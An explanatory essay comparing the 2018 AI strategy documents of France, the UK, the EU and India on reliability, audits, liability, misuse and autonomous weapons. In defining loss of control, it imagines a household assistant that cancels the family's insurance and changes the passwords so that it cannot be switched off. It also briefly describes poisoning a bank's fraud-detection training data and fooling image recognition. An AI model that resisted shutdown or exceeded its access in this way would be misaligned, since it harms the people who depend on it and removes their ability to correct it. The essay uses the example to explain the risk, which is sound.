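# National AI strategies and government AI reports of 2018: France, the United Kingdom, the European Union and India

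## The four documents, their authors and their force

Between March and June 2018, France, the United Kingdom, the European Union and India each produced an official document on what government should do about artificial intelligence (AI), roughly machines and software that do things people associate with intelligence. In March, the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani (2018) proposed a strategy for France in *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence*, written at the prime minister's request. A committee of the House of Lords, the upper house of the British Parliament, published *AI in the UK* (2018) on 16 April. The European Commission, the EU's executive, issued a policy statement, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), on 25 April. NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, released a discussion paper, *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*,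 on 4 June.

None of the four documents was a law, and the common label for them, "national AI strategies", is a little misleading. The British document advised a government that had its own plans, and only the European Commission was writing about money it managed itself.

### Why governments wrote AI strategies

The technical reason was deep learning, which trains software built from many layers of simple computing units on large numbers of examples. In the European Commission's illustration, a program trained on enough labelled pictures of planes can identify planes in pictures it has never processed before, in some cases more accurately than people can. Villani points out that many of the algorithms in use dated from the 1960s and 1970s. Far more data and computing power became available in the 2010s. Villani admits that as a young mathematician in the 1990s he, like many of his peers,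 badly underestimated the field.

According to the European Commission's figures, the US government spent about €970 million on unclassified AI research in 2016. Private investment that year was between €2.4 billion and €3.2 billion in Europe, compared with €6.5–9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1–18.6 billion in North America. Canada adopted a national AI strategy in March 2017, and China followed in July with a development plan that aimed for world leadership by 2030.

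Villani was the bluntest about what falling behind would mean. He wrote that France and Europe were already "cybercolonies" in many respects, a term he took from a 2013 report by a French senator. His examples were the education ministry's agreement with Microsoft and the internal security service's use of software from Palantir, an American company with links to the CIA. He argued that whoever leads in AI will control the systems it transforms and earn most of the profit from them, so countries that merely buy those systems lose some of their independence. The Commission made the same point more mildly, warning that Europe might become a consumer of solutions from elsewhere.

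NITI Aayog worried that a country that waited a few years to set up a strategy would probably never catch up, but it also wanted India to exploit a "late-movers' advantage" by adapting what others had invented. These claims are compatible only if a country can still catch up when it is late in inventing but not when it is late in organising, which seems to be roughly what NITI Aayog assumed.

### France

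Prime Minister Édouard Philippe gave Villani six months, from 8 September 2017 to 8 March 2018. Villani's small full-time team included a senior researcher from Inria (the national computer science institute), several staff of the French Digital Council and an engineer from the defence procurement agency. They consulted hundreds of experts, collected ideas from thousands of members of the public through an online platform, and travelled to places including Palo Alto, Beijing and Tel Aviv. Two science fiction writers contributed short stories to the report. The report made recommendations, which the government was free to reject.

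Villani wanted France to concentrate on health, ecology, transport, and defence and security. He chose these sectors because they serve the general interest, France and Europe might have an advantage in them, and he thought they needed the state to organise them. His main instrument was data. A few very large companies got most of the benefit from it, so he proposed that the state encourage firms to pool their data, act as the trusted third party between them, and in some circumstances require data of public interest to be opened. He did not think a "European Google" was the right approach.

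President Emmanuel Macron announced the strategy itself at the Collège de France in Paris on 29 March, the day after Villani presented the report. The French Ministry of Higher Education and Research puts public funding at €1.5 billion over the whole presidential term, which ran to 2022, and groups the measures under talent, the spread of AI through the economy and society, and ethics. Macron promised support for research, the release of new public data sets and rules that would let companies experiment, according to Digital Watch's *French president launches national AI strategy*. Inria was to create a national research programme with four or five partners, The Connexion reported.

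Macron did not adopt all of Villani's recommendations in full. Villani had called for doubling young researchers' pay and tripling the number of AI students within three years, according to ARY News' *France prepares 1.5 billion euro push to foster AI research* (2018). In his speech, Macron spoke of doubling the number of people studying and researching AI, according to The Connexion. Two months later, NITI Aayog missed this difference in its survey of foreign strategies, which described France as trying to triple its AI graduates.

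Samsung, Fujitsu, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft all unveiled plans for AI research offices in France on the day of the announcement. Such offices help keep researchers in the country, but they do much less to reduce dependence on foreign firms. They may well increase it, since, as Villani complained, private and often foreign companies were already hiring researchers away from state laboratories every week.

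Macron went further on one point in an interview with *Wired*, published a few days after the speech. Algorithms that the French government deploys, and those of companies that receive public funding, would be open, according to EPIC's *French President* (2018), a notice by an American privacy organisation. Macron said this was because he had to be confident that they contained no unfair bias. He meant to rely on pressure for other companies: "We will increase the collective pressure to make these algorithms transparent." He also expected start-ups to begin advertising how their algorithms worked, which would "increase the pressure on private players", according to BloombergQuint's *Tech Must Open Up About Algorithms as AI Takes Hold, Macron Says* (2018). The promise of openness covered only the algorithms of the government and publicly funded companies, and it was not binding because he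 made it in an interview.

### The United Kingdom

The House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of Parliament, appointed a select committee on 29 June 2017 "to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of advances in ...". Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, chaired the committee. Its thirteen members included the sociologist Lord Giddens, the film producer Lord Puttnam, the science writer Viscount Ridley and the Bishop of Oxford.

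A select committee takes evidence and makes recommendations, but it cannot spend money, pass laws or tell ministers what to do. By convention the government must reply in writing, which it did in June 2018. The Lords' report shows what a well-informed group of legislators thought the government ought to do. The British government's own decisions are mainly in its industrial strategy of November 2017 and the "sector deal" for AI of late April 2018, a package of public and private support worth nearly £1 billion.

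The House of Lords committee thought Britain was well placed to be among the world leaders in AI, and many of its recommendations were economic. It asked for a growth fund for small and medium-sized AI companies, PhD places with the private sector sharing the cost, more visas for people with AI skills, and public purchasing that favoured AI development. It used the National Health Service as its case study. It also called on the government and the competition regulator to review whether big technology companies were monopolising data, a concern it shared with Villani.

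The committee further urged investment in areas of AI other than deep learning. (As a forecast of where progress would come from this has aged badly, since the large language models of the following years came out of deep learning. As insurance against a single line of research running dry it was reasonable enough.)

The committee held that AI-specific rules were "not appropriate at this stage". It wanted existing regulators to be given more resources to handle AI in their own sectors, and offered five principles for a shared ethical code in the meantime. It also recommended that the government convene a global summit on norms for the design and use of AI.

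### The European Union

The Commission published its document on 25 April as a Communication, which announces what the Commission intends to do and binds neither member states nor companies. The document still carried more weight than the French or British reports, because the Commission proposes nearly all EU legislation and runs the EU's research programmes. It also had political backing. In October 2017 the heads of government had asked for a European approach to AI, and on 10 April 2018 twenty-four member states (including the United Kingdom) and Norway had signed a declaration of cooperation.

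The Communication aims to raise the EU's technological capacity and the use of AI across the economy, prepare for changes in work and education, and ensure "an appropriate ethical and legal framework". The Commission's power over these aims varied. Member states are responsible for schools and training, so the Commission could mostly fund pilots and gather evidence in those areas.

Public and private spending on AI research and development in the EU was an estimated €4–5 billion in 2017. The Commission wanted to raise this to "at least EUR 20 billion by the end of 2020". A later passage shows that this is a total for 2018 to 2020, or around €7 billion a year, not an annual figure. For the decade after 2020, the target was more than €20 billion per year.

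| | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Commission money, from the Horizon 2020 research programme | about €1.5 billion | 2018–2020 |
| Extra investment expected through existing public-private partnerships | €2.5 billion | 2018–2020 |
| Target for all public and private investment in the EU | at least €20 billion in total | 2018–2020 |
| Target after that | more than €20 billion a year | the following decade |

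Some arithmetic helps here. Had spending simply continued at the 2017 rate, three years would have yielded €12–15 billion, so the first target asked for perhaps €5–8 billion of additional money. That is ambitious but imaginable. The later target means nearly tripling annual investment again, and the Communication does not explain where the money would come from; it adds that the goal does not prejudge the next EU budget. The Commission's own €1.5 billion was an increase of about 70 percent for AI, but it came from within the existing budget, and it made up less than a tenth of the €20 billion. The rest depended on governments and companies. (It is also a different €1.5 billion from Macron's, which was French national money over five years.)

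On ethics, the Commission promised a European AI Alliance, a forum open to companies, unions, consumer groups and others, and draft guidelines by the end of 2018. In June 2018 it appointed a smaller advisory body, the High-Level Expert Group (HLEG), to draft the guidelines. The group had 52 members from universities, industry and civil society and was chaired by Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia. Google, IBM, SAP and the European consumers' organisation BEUC were represented. Members also included the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Thomas Metzinger, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had for years financed research on existential risk from AI. The group could not make rules, so its influence would depend on whether the Commission used its work, beginning with the ethics guidelines it finished in 2019.

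### India

India's paper had two starting points, a task force report and a budget announcement. The government set up a task force on AI in August 2017, which reported in January 2018 and recommended a national mission to coordinate AI work across ministries. In the budget speech of 1 February 2018, the government announced that NITI Aayog would start a national programme on AI, including research and development. A week later, a committee of senior civil servants told NITI Aayog to write a national strategy, and NITI Aayog posted the discussion paper on its website on 4 June, according to SCC Online's *Finalisation of National Artificial Intelligence Mission* (2018).

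The budget speech gave no sum for AI. It doubled the allocation for Digital India to 3,073 crore rupees (30.73 billion), but that programme is much wider than AI, so the figure is not an AI budget. NITI Aayog had replaced the Planning Commission in 2015 but did not inherit its power to distribute funds.

Four NITI Aayog staff did much of the writing, with outside help. In the acknowledgements, NITI Aayog thanks Nvidia, Intel, IBM, McKinsey and Accenture, and singles out Accenture for its part in producing the report. Outside help is also visible in the proposal for a national cloud computing platform for AI, where the box describing the platform credits Nvidia, which sells the chips it would need. Nvidia's interest is a reason to want a second opinion on the specification, though it does not make the proposal wrong.

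The five priority sectors are healthcare, agriculture, education, smart cities and infrastructure, and smart mobility and transportation. NITI Aayog picked sectors where it expected private investment alone to fall short of what society needs. Agriculture is the clearest case. India's economy depends heavily on it, but McKinsey had ranked it in the bottom third of 19 sectors for the potential value of AI, which might explain why companies were neglecting it. The list omits defence, one of Villani's four priorities. The paper also presents India as a "garage" where companies could develop AI products for other developing countries.

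Research was India's weak point. By one count, the country had 386 of the world's roughly 22,000 AI researchers with doctorates, and conversations with leading researchers suggested that fewer than fifty people there were doing serious work. NITI Aayog proposed two tiers of centres in response. Centres of Research Excellence (COREs) at top universities would do basic research, and industry-led International Centres of Transformational AI (ICTAIs) would turn the results into applications for the five sectors.

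In the foreword, NITI Aayog's chief executive, Amitabh Kant, writes that specifics such as execution and financial implications "have been consciously avoided" because they needed wider consultation. The paper mostly avoids them, but it does suggest 50–100 crore rupees for each CORE and 200–500 crore for each ICTAI over its first five years (very roughly €6–13 million and €25–64 million at the exchange rates of the time). It gives no timetable and does not fix the number of centres, which would be needed to calculate a total, so a finance ministry could not have acted on it as it stood.

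### Three senses of safety

The four documents mostly discuss narrow AI, meaning systems that perform specific tasks. NITI Aayog's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 but could not have played noughts and crosses. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with intellectual abilities as broad as a human's, or greater. Superintelligence means an AI system whose abilities far surpass those of humans. The Lords mention it mainly to set it aside. NITI Aayog also includes consciousness in its account of superintelligence, which is confusing because a machine could in principle outperform people at everything without having any inner experience. The Commission's definition does not distinguish between narrow and general systems.

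"Safety" is harder to define because the documents group concerns under different headings. The Commission mostly uses the word for product safety and puts crime and attacks under "security". NITI Aayog uses "security" for who pays when an AI product does damage. Comparing the documents heading by heading would therefore soon lead to errors, so it is better to define three meanings in advance.

Reliability means that a system works as intended and that people can find, explain and correct its errors. A bank's loan software is unreliable if it rejects a creditworthy applicant and nobody at the bank can work out why.

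Misuse is when people use or attack AI to do harm. For example, the Lords' report opens with an imagined ordinary day in which you receive an email asking for your bank login, apparently from your partner and in a perfect copy of his style. The software behind the email may be working flawlessly, and the fault lies with the sender.

Loss of control occurs when a highly capable AI system acts against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop it. Suppose a household assistant with access to all the family's accounts is told to cut spending. It cancels the health insurance, and when the family tries to switch it off, they find that it has already changed the passwords, because it could not keep cutting spending if it were switched off. This can happen without anyone intending harm, and in a narrow sense the assistant is doing its job very well. No household product could have done this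 in 2018, which is partly why the subject was easy to postpone.

The sections that follow compare the four documents on each of these meanings, beginning with reliability, where they had the most to offer.

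## Systems that fail or cannot be explained: explanation, audit and liability

All four documents made concrete proposals about reliability, which was not true of misuse or loss of control. Villani designed a test that an auditor could run, the Lords set a condition for putting a system into use, and each document addressed who should pay for damage. Many of these proposals responded to a technical difficulty known as the black box.

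### The black box

In older software, a programmer writes the rules. Villani gives the example of a loan program that refuses anyone whose monthly income is below a set amount. If the bank turns you down, somebody can look up which rule applied and tell you.

Deep learning works without such a list. A network that sorts photographs of cats and dogs takes in thousands of pixels. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by "weights", adds up the results and, after a simple adjustment, passes the sum to the next layer. Training means changing the weights, of which there may be millions, until the network gives the right answers. An engineer could print out every weight and follow every multiplication, and still be unable to give a reason that a person would recognise as one. Villani thought the problem was the lack of an intelligible account of which features of a case led to the result,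 more than the type of model.

Explanation hardly matters when a system identifies cats and dogs, but Villani thought it a question of principle for loans, jobs, housing, justice and health. He argued that people cannot justify a decision they cannot explain, and that society should not accept such decisions. He admitted that methods that were easier to explain generally performed worse than deep learning. He therefore wanted France to fund research modelled on Explainable AI, a programme that DARPA, the American military research agency, had launched in 2016. The programme covered more understandable models, better user interfaces and the psychology of what people find a satisfactory explanation.

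NITI Aayog admired the same programme. It wanted developers to aim for explainability, meaning understandable reasons for a decision, rather than publish their code, which few customers could read. It also warned that people who know what an algorithm measures may change their behaviour to game it. Abraham, Hickok and colleagues criticised this position in *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*, written for the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation. They argued that explanations alone would not be enough, and wanted source code to be available in some circumstances and outside audits of the AI that government uses. They also complained that NITI Aayog had not discussed the trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

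### The Lords' rule on explanation

The House of Lords committee doubted that experts could ever get a full technical view of some systems, but it wanted regulators in safety-critical fields to have the power to insist on more transparent kinds of AI, even if these were somewhat less accurate. It also said that nobody should deploy a system that could substantially affect a person's life unless the system can generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay the use of deep neural networks for some purposes.

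The Lords' rule was stronger than the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018, because it also covered decisions that were only partly automated. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of a decision only where the decision rests solely on automated processing. Michael Veale, a researcher at University College London, told the committee that few highly significant decisions are fully automated. Usually a person decides with help from software, as in the detection of child abuse.

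Suppose a hospital scans 10,000 people with early cancer. An opaque network misses 500 of the tumours, and the best explainable system misses 1,000. The rule would bar the hospital from using the opaque network, so 500 more people would go home with an undetected tumour, in return for explanations that most of them would never have asked for. That is hard to defend, especially for a committee that had chosen the National Health Service as its case study. Some witnesses had also told the committee that human experts often cannot explain their own judgements.

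The best defence of the rule is that the figure of 500 might be wrong. The network may have learned that scans from the portable machine, which staff wheel to the sickest patients, usually show disease. It would then do well in tests at that hospital and badly elsewhere. An explanation that pointed to the machine's label in the corner of the image would expose the mistake, although an explanation can also be false and still satisfy everybody. A trial at other hospitals would expose the mistake too. A group of Edinburgh University experts suggested something close to this to the House of Lords, proposing that critical systems be licensed only if they pass standardised tests, however they work internally.

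A loan is different. No later scan will show whether the rejected applicant would have repaid, so the applicant's main protection is to contest the reasons, and for that there have to be reasons. Chris Reed, a law professor at Queen Mary University of London, offered the committee a distinction that helps here. He thought people could accept a system they did not understand in advance if the benefit to society was large and compensation could cover any loss, but not if it put fundamental rights at risk. The committee would probably have done better to build its rule on this. (It does not fully settle the cancer case, since money is poor compensation for a missed tumour.)

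### Audits and impact assessments

Villani proposed a body of experts to audit algorithms without waiting for explainability research to succeed. An audit is an outside check of a system's behaviour, data or code against legal and ethical standards. Auditors often would not need to read the code. To test a recruitment site for sex discrimination, they would submit a very large number of CVs from invented men and women with the same careers, then compare how many interviews each group gets and what salaries the site proposes.

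Suppose the auditors send the site 10,000 CVs for each sex, and 30 percent of the men but 24 percent of the women get an interview. With samples this large, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than a percentage point or two. The auditors therefore know that the site treats men and women differently, but not whether the fault lies in the algorithm or in its training data.

Because the careers in the test match, it cannot detect a site that marks down everyone who has taken five years off work, even if far more women than men have done so. As Villani explains, the law also forbids criteria that seem harmless but put some people at a disadvantage without good justification. To find those, auditors would also have to submit a realistic mix of careers, and someone would then have to decide which differences in the results are justified.

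That decision can be difficult even when everyone has the figures. Villani's cautionary example was COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica reported in 2016 that it overestimated the risk for black defendants and underestimated it for white ones. In a hypothetical example, two groups each contain 100 defendants, of whom 50 will reoffend in the first group and 20 in the second. In both groups, the software flags 80 percent of those who will reoffend, and 80 percent of the people it flags do reoffend.

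| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged as high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged correctly | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged wrongly | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

The software treats the groups alike on the first two measures, but a person in group A who would never have reoffended is four times as likely to get a high-risk label. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the software makes mistakes, equalising this last figure will make one of the first two measures unequal. An auditor therefore needs to know which kind of fairness the law requires. Abraham and colleagues criticised NITI Aayog for leaving this question out.

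Villani expected resistance to audits because companies guard their trade secrets, and he wrote that the skills to audit machine learning were almost non-existent. He suggested that the authorities could force a provider to open an interface for testing with artificial users, and he wanted certified audits that would count as evidence in court. He also wanted public support for journalists and associations who carry out audits. ProPublica had five highly qualified full-time experts, and he doubted that France had anything similar.

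Cédric Villani proposed that developers carry out a discrimination impact assessment before releasing a system. European law already required companies to assess the privacy risks of some kinds of data processing in advance, and he wanted developers to do the same for discrimination, with free software to help the less experienced. A company would assess itself, correct any problems it found and have its records ready for an inspector. This is cheaper than an audit but weaker, because the company judges its own work, so it makes most sense when combined with audits.

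The other reports proposed less. The House of Lords committee asked the government to fund tools for auditing training data, with applications for funding by spring 2019. NITI Aayog suggested identifying biases case by case and finding ways to reduce them. Abraham and colleagues objected that NITI Aayog named no regulatory tools for doing so, such as discrimination impact assessments.

### Who pays for the damage

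Liability means the legal rules that decide who pays when a product or decision causes harm. Villani wrote that organisations deploying AI must remain legally responsible for damage, but did not specify the terms. On predictive software for police and courts, he insisted that a procedure fixed in advance should always make it possible to hold a human being responsible. He also saw that this safeguard might be weak, because a judge who frees a prisoner against the software's advice has to defend the decision, while one who follows the advice is safe and may just go along with it. French associations could already bring group lawsuits to stop a misuse of personal data, and his most practical proposal was to let victims also receive compensation through them.

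Lawyers who gave evidence to the House of Lords committee disagreed about whether existing law would be adequate. In a negligence case, the victim has to show that somebody fell short of reasonable care and that the harm was foreseeable. The law firm Kemp Little argued that AI challenges both ideas, because nobody may be able to say how the system reached its decision. Reed said that "the law will find a solution", because there is always a person using the algorithm whom the courts can hold responsible. Karen Yeung, then a law professor at King's College London, answered that by the time a court finds its solution "somebody will have been harmed already". Reed conceded that getting information from designers abroad could make such cases very expensive and slow, which gives her objection some support. The committee could not tell whether the law needed new mechanisms, and asked the Law Commission,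 the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, to find out as soon as possible.

The European Commission had more existing law to build on. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a producer must compensate a consumer injured by its defective product, even if the producer was not careless. EU safety rules for products such as machinery, toys and medical devices also cover both intended use and foreseeable misuse. However, these rules apply to the product as it was when it went on sale, and a robot that keeps learning may later behave in ways nobody envisaged. The Commission promised to publish guidance on applying the directive to new technology, and a report on gaps in the safety and liability rules, by mid-2019.

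NITI Aayog's paper for India, by contrast, suggested a negligence test in place of strict liability, which applies without fault. Developers who had taken appropriate steps to design, test, monitor and improve a product would have "safe harbours" that limited their liability. Each party would pay only for its own share of the damage, and nobody could sue over harm that was only feared.

In the EU, a patient injured by diagnostic software must prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused her injury. Under NITI Aayog's scheme she must also prove negligence, and a developer with good test records may escape liability. If she wins, and the court assigns 40 percent of the blame to the developer and 60 percent to a clinic that has since gone bankrupt, she recovers only 40 percent of her damages. Under joint and several liability, which NITI Aayog wanted to avoid, she could have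 claimed the whole sum from the developer. NITI Aayog's scheme therefore puts much of the loss on the person least able to find out how the software failed, although there is a case for sparing a small start-up the cost of uses it never expected.

NITI Aayog justified its approach by analogy with airlines, which became safe because investigators examined every accident to find out what had failed and how to prevent it. This is a good idea, but air accident investigators have legal powers and airlines must report accidents to them, while NITI Aayog proposed neither an investigating body nor a duty to report. Airlines also did not need a negligence test to become safe. On international flights, they owe injured passengers compensation up to a set sum without proof of fault.

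Abraham and colleagues thought safe harbours were premature until India had proper testing standards, particularly in healthcare and autonomous transport. They also wanted a human in the loop wherever a system posed significant risks to safety or human rights, and kill switches on all AI that moves physical things. They found nothing in NITI Aayog's paper about redress on privacy, but NITI Aayog did back a data protection law, then in preparation, with informed consent and deterrent penalties. It also recommended research on differential privacy, a mathematical technique for producing statistics about a population while revealing almost nothing about whether any one person's data was included.

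### Voluntary codes or law

The House of Lords committee intended its five principles as the start of an AI Code for companies and public bodies. Under these principles, AI should serve the common good, and it should be intelligible and fair. Nobody should use it to diminish the data rights or privacy of individuals, families or communities. All citizens should have the right to an education that lets them flourish alongside AI. Nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. The code would have no legal force, at least at first. A body such as the new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation could check on those who signed up and, in extreme cases, withdraw its seal of approval.

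Many of the committee's witnesses opposed a general AI law, and some of their reasons were good. Reed thought no single set of rules could suit all AI. Jerry Fishenden of the University of Surrey predicted that companies would stop calling their products AI. Others said detailed rules would be out of date by the time Parliament passed them. Few of those who wanted regulation could say what it should contain. Joseph Reger of Fujitsu said AI needed no regulation because it was a competitive race, though he also wanted new definitions of liability "very soon".

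The technology investor Eileen Burbidge supported voluntary codes, arguing that companies with ethics boards and clear principles would attract more customers. This works where the customer suffers from bad conduct and can go elsewhere, but it does not help a job applicant whose CV is rejected by a recruitment site, because the site's customer is the employer. Mike Lynch, a software entrepreneur, said voluntary measures could not work because people did not agree on what was acceptable. When the committee asked Timothy Lanfear of Nvidia how his company made sure that staff followed its ethical principles, he struggled to answer.

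The committee had further evidence against its own preference. It called AdChoices, an earlier voluntary scheme in online advertising, largely ineffective, and complained that the government's ethical framework for data science had made little progress since 2016. Its choice still made sense as a stopgap. The committee said the code could become the basis for law, but it named no date or event that would trigger the change.

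The European Commission also began with voluntary guidance, but was clearer that self-regulation could supply only "a first set of benchmarks" and that it would review the law if necessary. Its advisory group, the HLEG, published draft guidelines in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final version on 8 April 2019, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). Trustworthy AI, in the group's definition, is lawful, ethical and robust. The group turned this into seven requirements:

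1. human agency and oversight
2. technical robustness and safety
3. privacy and data governance
4. transparency
5. diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
6. societal and environmental well-being
7. accountability

Technical robustness and safety has four parts. A system should resist attacks, including those that fool image recognition. It should have a fallback plan, such as handing over to a human operator or to a simpler program with fixed rules. It should be accurate, and where it cannot avoid occasional errors it should indicate how likely they are. It should also work across a range of situations and give the same results under the same conditions, so that others can check it. The group was more flexible about explanation than the Lords, accepting that where nobody can explain an output, other safeguards such as audits and good records may have to take the place of an explanation.

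Each requirement in the guidelines came with questions to help companies check their own systems, according to SCL's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), a notice from a British society for technology lawyers. FERMA, a federation of European risk managers, noted that the guidelines could shape later EU law.

### What became law

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. For "high-risk" systems, which include software for recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, companies must manage risks, check data quality, keep records, provide for human oversight and reach a suitable level of accuracy and robustness. Some users of these systems, mainly public bodies, banks and insurers, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before using them. This resembles Villani's impact assessment, except that he wanted the developer to do it. The Act does not ban opaque models,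 which the Lords' rule would have done in many cases.

The duties on high-risk systems do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and guidance were late and national authorities were slow to set up, as the law firm CMS explains. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, machinery and vehicles, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The duties will therefore reach diagnostic software, which made the Lords' rule awkward, more than ten years after the Lords' report.

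In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and to prove that an AI system had caused their loss. The Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The EU did, however, adopt a revised Product Liability Directive in 2024, which applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and takes account of a product's ability to keep learning. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect, a court may presume one. These changes help injured patients considerably but do not help rejected job applicants, because the directive covers injury and damage to property or data, but not discrimination.

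India has stayed closer to NITI Aayog's position. Parliament passed a data protection law in 2023, but the electronics ministry's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 advise against a separate AI law for now and rely on existing laws and voluntary measures. They do recommend a national database of AI incidents, which would be a small part of what the comparison with airlines implied was needed.

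## Misuse, security and autonomous weapons

Two months before the Lords reported, 26 researchers warned in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) that AI would soon help criminals, hostile states and terrorists. The paper built on a workshop held in Oxford a year earlier. The researchers came from institutes at Oxford and Cambridge that studied existential risk, the AI company OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights organisation) and several other bodies. Two of them, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic.

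Their main warning was that AI could reduce the labour an attack requires. Phishing means sending fraudulent messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money, and fraudsters used to have to choose between reaching many people and being convincing. Suppose a fraudster gets one victim a day, either by writing 20 personalised emails, of which one in 20 works, or by sending 10,000 identical ones, of which one in 10,000 works. Software that wrote 10,000 personalised emails a day would get him 500 victims at the same success rate as the 20 he wrote himself.

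Brundage and colleagues therefore expected more attackers, more frequent attacks and more targets. They also expected attacks that people could not carry out unaided, such as attacks by swarms of thousands of tiny drones, and attacks on the AI systems that defenders use. Their examples included hacking, faked videos and targeted propaganda. They looked only about five years ahead, left out accidents, and did not settle whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in the long run.

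The Lords cited this work as the source for the fake email in their imagined day. They had less evidence that criminals were already using AI. Their best evidence was an opinion poll of people who sell or buy protection against hackers, taken at a 2017 security conference, in which 62 percent believed that hackers were using machine learning.

### Attacks on AI systems

AI systems can also be attacked. An attacker can alter a picture or a road sign so slightly that people don't notice, but image recognition software mistakes it for a completely different object. Lyndon Drake, a clergyman who gave written evidence to the House of Lords committee, imagined somebody crashing a self-driving car by showing it a printed picture. He accepted that people can fool older software and human drivers too, but when an AI system is a black box, engineers often can't trace and correct the mistake. The committee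 noted that most of the known tricks stopped working if the image was rotated or enlarged a little, although recent experiments had produced sturdier ones.

Attackers can also corrupt the data a system learns from. If a gang spends a year making small, odd payments that nobody disputes, a bank that trains its fraud detection software on that year's records will teach the software that such payments are harmless. NCC Group, a cybersecurity company, told the committee that such attacks might be extraordinarily difficult to prosecute unless someone could trace the tainted data to its source. It wanted companies to vet their data suppliers and suggested compulsory outside checks, especially of AI that protects other systems.

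The committee did not adopt the compulsory checks. It asked for research on protecting datasets, followed by guidance, and wanted the government's cybersecurity strategy to cover the risks of AI. An interim version of the strategy had mentioned only the opportunities, which surprised the committee at a time when ministers were pressing to open up more public data. Villani's plan for companies to pool their data has the same weakness, since each new contributor is another possible source of bad data.

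### Research that others could misuse

The committee's main recommendation was that universities and research councils should fund AI research only after applicants had explained how others might misuse it and what they would do to prevent that. The UK Government replied in June 2018 that UK Research and Innovation, the state funding body, agreed. The funding body kept its existing procedure, saying that its peer reviewers already considered ethical issues and would take AI into account.

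Even a strict version of the condition would have had limits. Applicants describe the dangers before they know their results, and they have a reason to understate those dangers. Companies that fund their own research don't need to apply. The condition would still have been worthwhile, because it takes little effort and makes researchers consider the dangers at least once.

On a visit to Cambridge, the committee heard a more drastic idea from researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. They thought their colleagues in AI were often naive about how others might use their work, and suggested that about 1 percent of research, on applications with a high risk of misuse, should not be published. (The committee's wording could mean 1 percent of all AI research or 1 percent of the research on risky applications, which would be far less.) Brundage and colleagues made a related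 but more tentative proposal that the field explore assessing risks before publication and giving users access to systems through a central provider.

Mark Briers of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, told the committee that researchers have a duty to ensure their results do not lend themselves to obvious misuse. He preferred "principles and guidelines, as opposed to definitive rules", citing 3D printing, which can produce illegal guns but has also led to major medical advances. Chris Hankin of Imperial College London agreed and pointed to "bug bounties", which software companies pay to people who report security flaws so that the companies can fix them before the public finds out.

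Hankin's example supports the Cambridge researchers more than he seems to have intended, because a bug bounty works by delaying publication. Delay is enough when a company can repair its software within weeks, but not when the weakness is the human tendency to trust an email that sounds like one's husband, which nobody can repair. If a discovery exposes a weakness that cannot be repaired, the choice is between publishing it and withholding it for a long time, and guidelines do not specify who should make that choice. The committee did not adopt the 1 percent proposal.

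### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The committee admitted that it had not examined military AI in depth. It concentrated on autonomous weapons and quickly found that its witnesses disagreed about what the term meant.

Experts disagreed about whether the Israeli Harpy drone, which circles over an area, looks for enemy radar and dives into it, is an autonomous weapon. Alvin Wilby of the defence company Thales said it was, because it decides which target to attack. Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics at the University of Sheffield, disagreed because he thought its computing was too simple to be called AI. He also complained that arms manufacturers emphasise the autonomy of their products in advertising but play it down at the United Nations.

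The official definitions of the time give three different answers:

| | What makes a weapon autonomous | Does the Harpy qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | It understands "higher-level intent and direction" and can choose what to do without depending on human oversight | No |
| France | It has no human supervision and no link to the chain of command, and it moves, adapts to its surroundings, targets and fires by itself | Perhaps, if nobody can contact it after launch |
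| United States | Once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention | Yes |

The Ministry of Defence would have called the Harpy drone "automated" because it follows fixed rules and cannot understand human intent. Under the French definition, a manufacturer could keep the Harpy from counting as autonomous by adding a radio link that lets an officer call it back, even if no officer ever used the link. The American definition depends only on who or what picks the target, so the Harpy counts as autonomous because it picks its own targets after launch.

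A ban based on the British definition would therefore have covered no existing weapon. The ministry wrote in 2017 that fully autonomous weapons did not exist and were unlikely to for many years, "if at all", so it gave up nothing by promising not to develop them. A ban based on the American definition would have covered the Harpy, and probably also missile defences such as the American Patriot, which can fire unless an operator overrides it within a short time. Governments have good reason to want to keep missile defences, but they could write an exemption for defensive systems into a treaty, which would be more honest than using a definition that excludes almost every weapon.

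Major Kitty McKendrick, a visiting fellow at the think tank Chatham House, gave the best argument for a narrow definition. She would not call a weapon genuinely autonomous if it looks for certain features and attacks on that basis, because its program is predictable. However, the results of using such a weapon can still be unpredictable. If an army moves a radar next to a hospital after a radar-seeking drone has taken off, the drone will attack as its designers intended, without anyone having considered the hospital. This lack of human judgment is the main worry about autonomous weapons, however simple or sophisticated they are.

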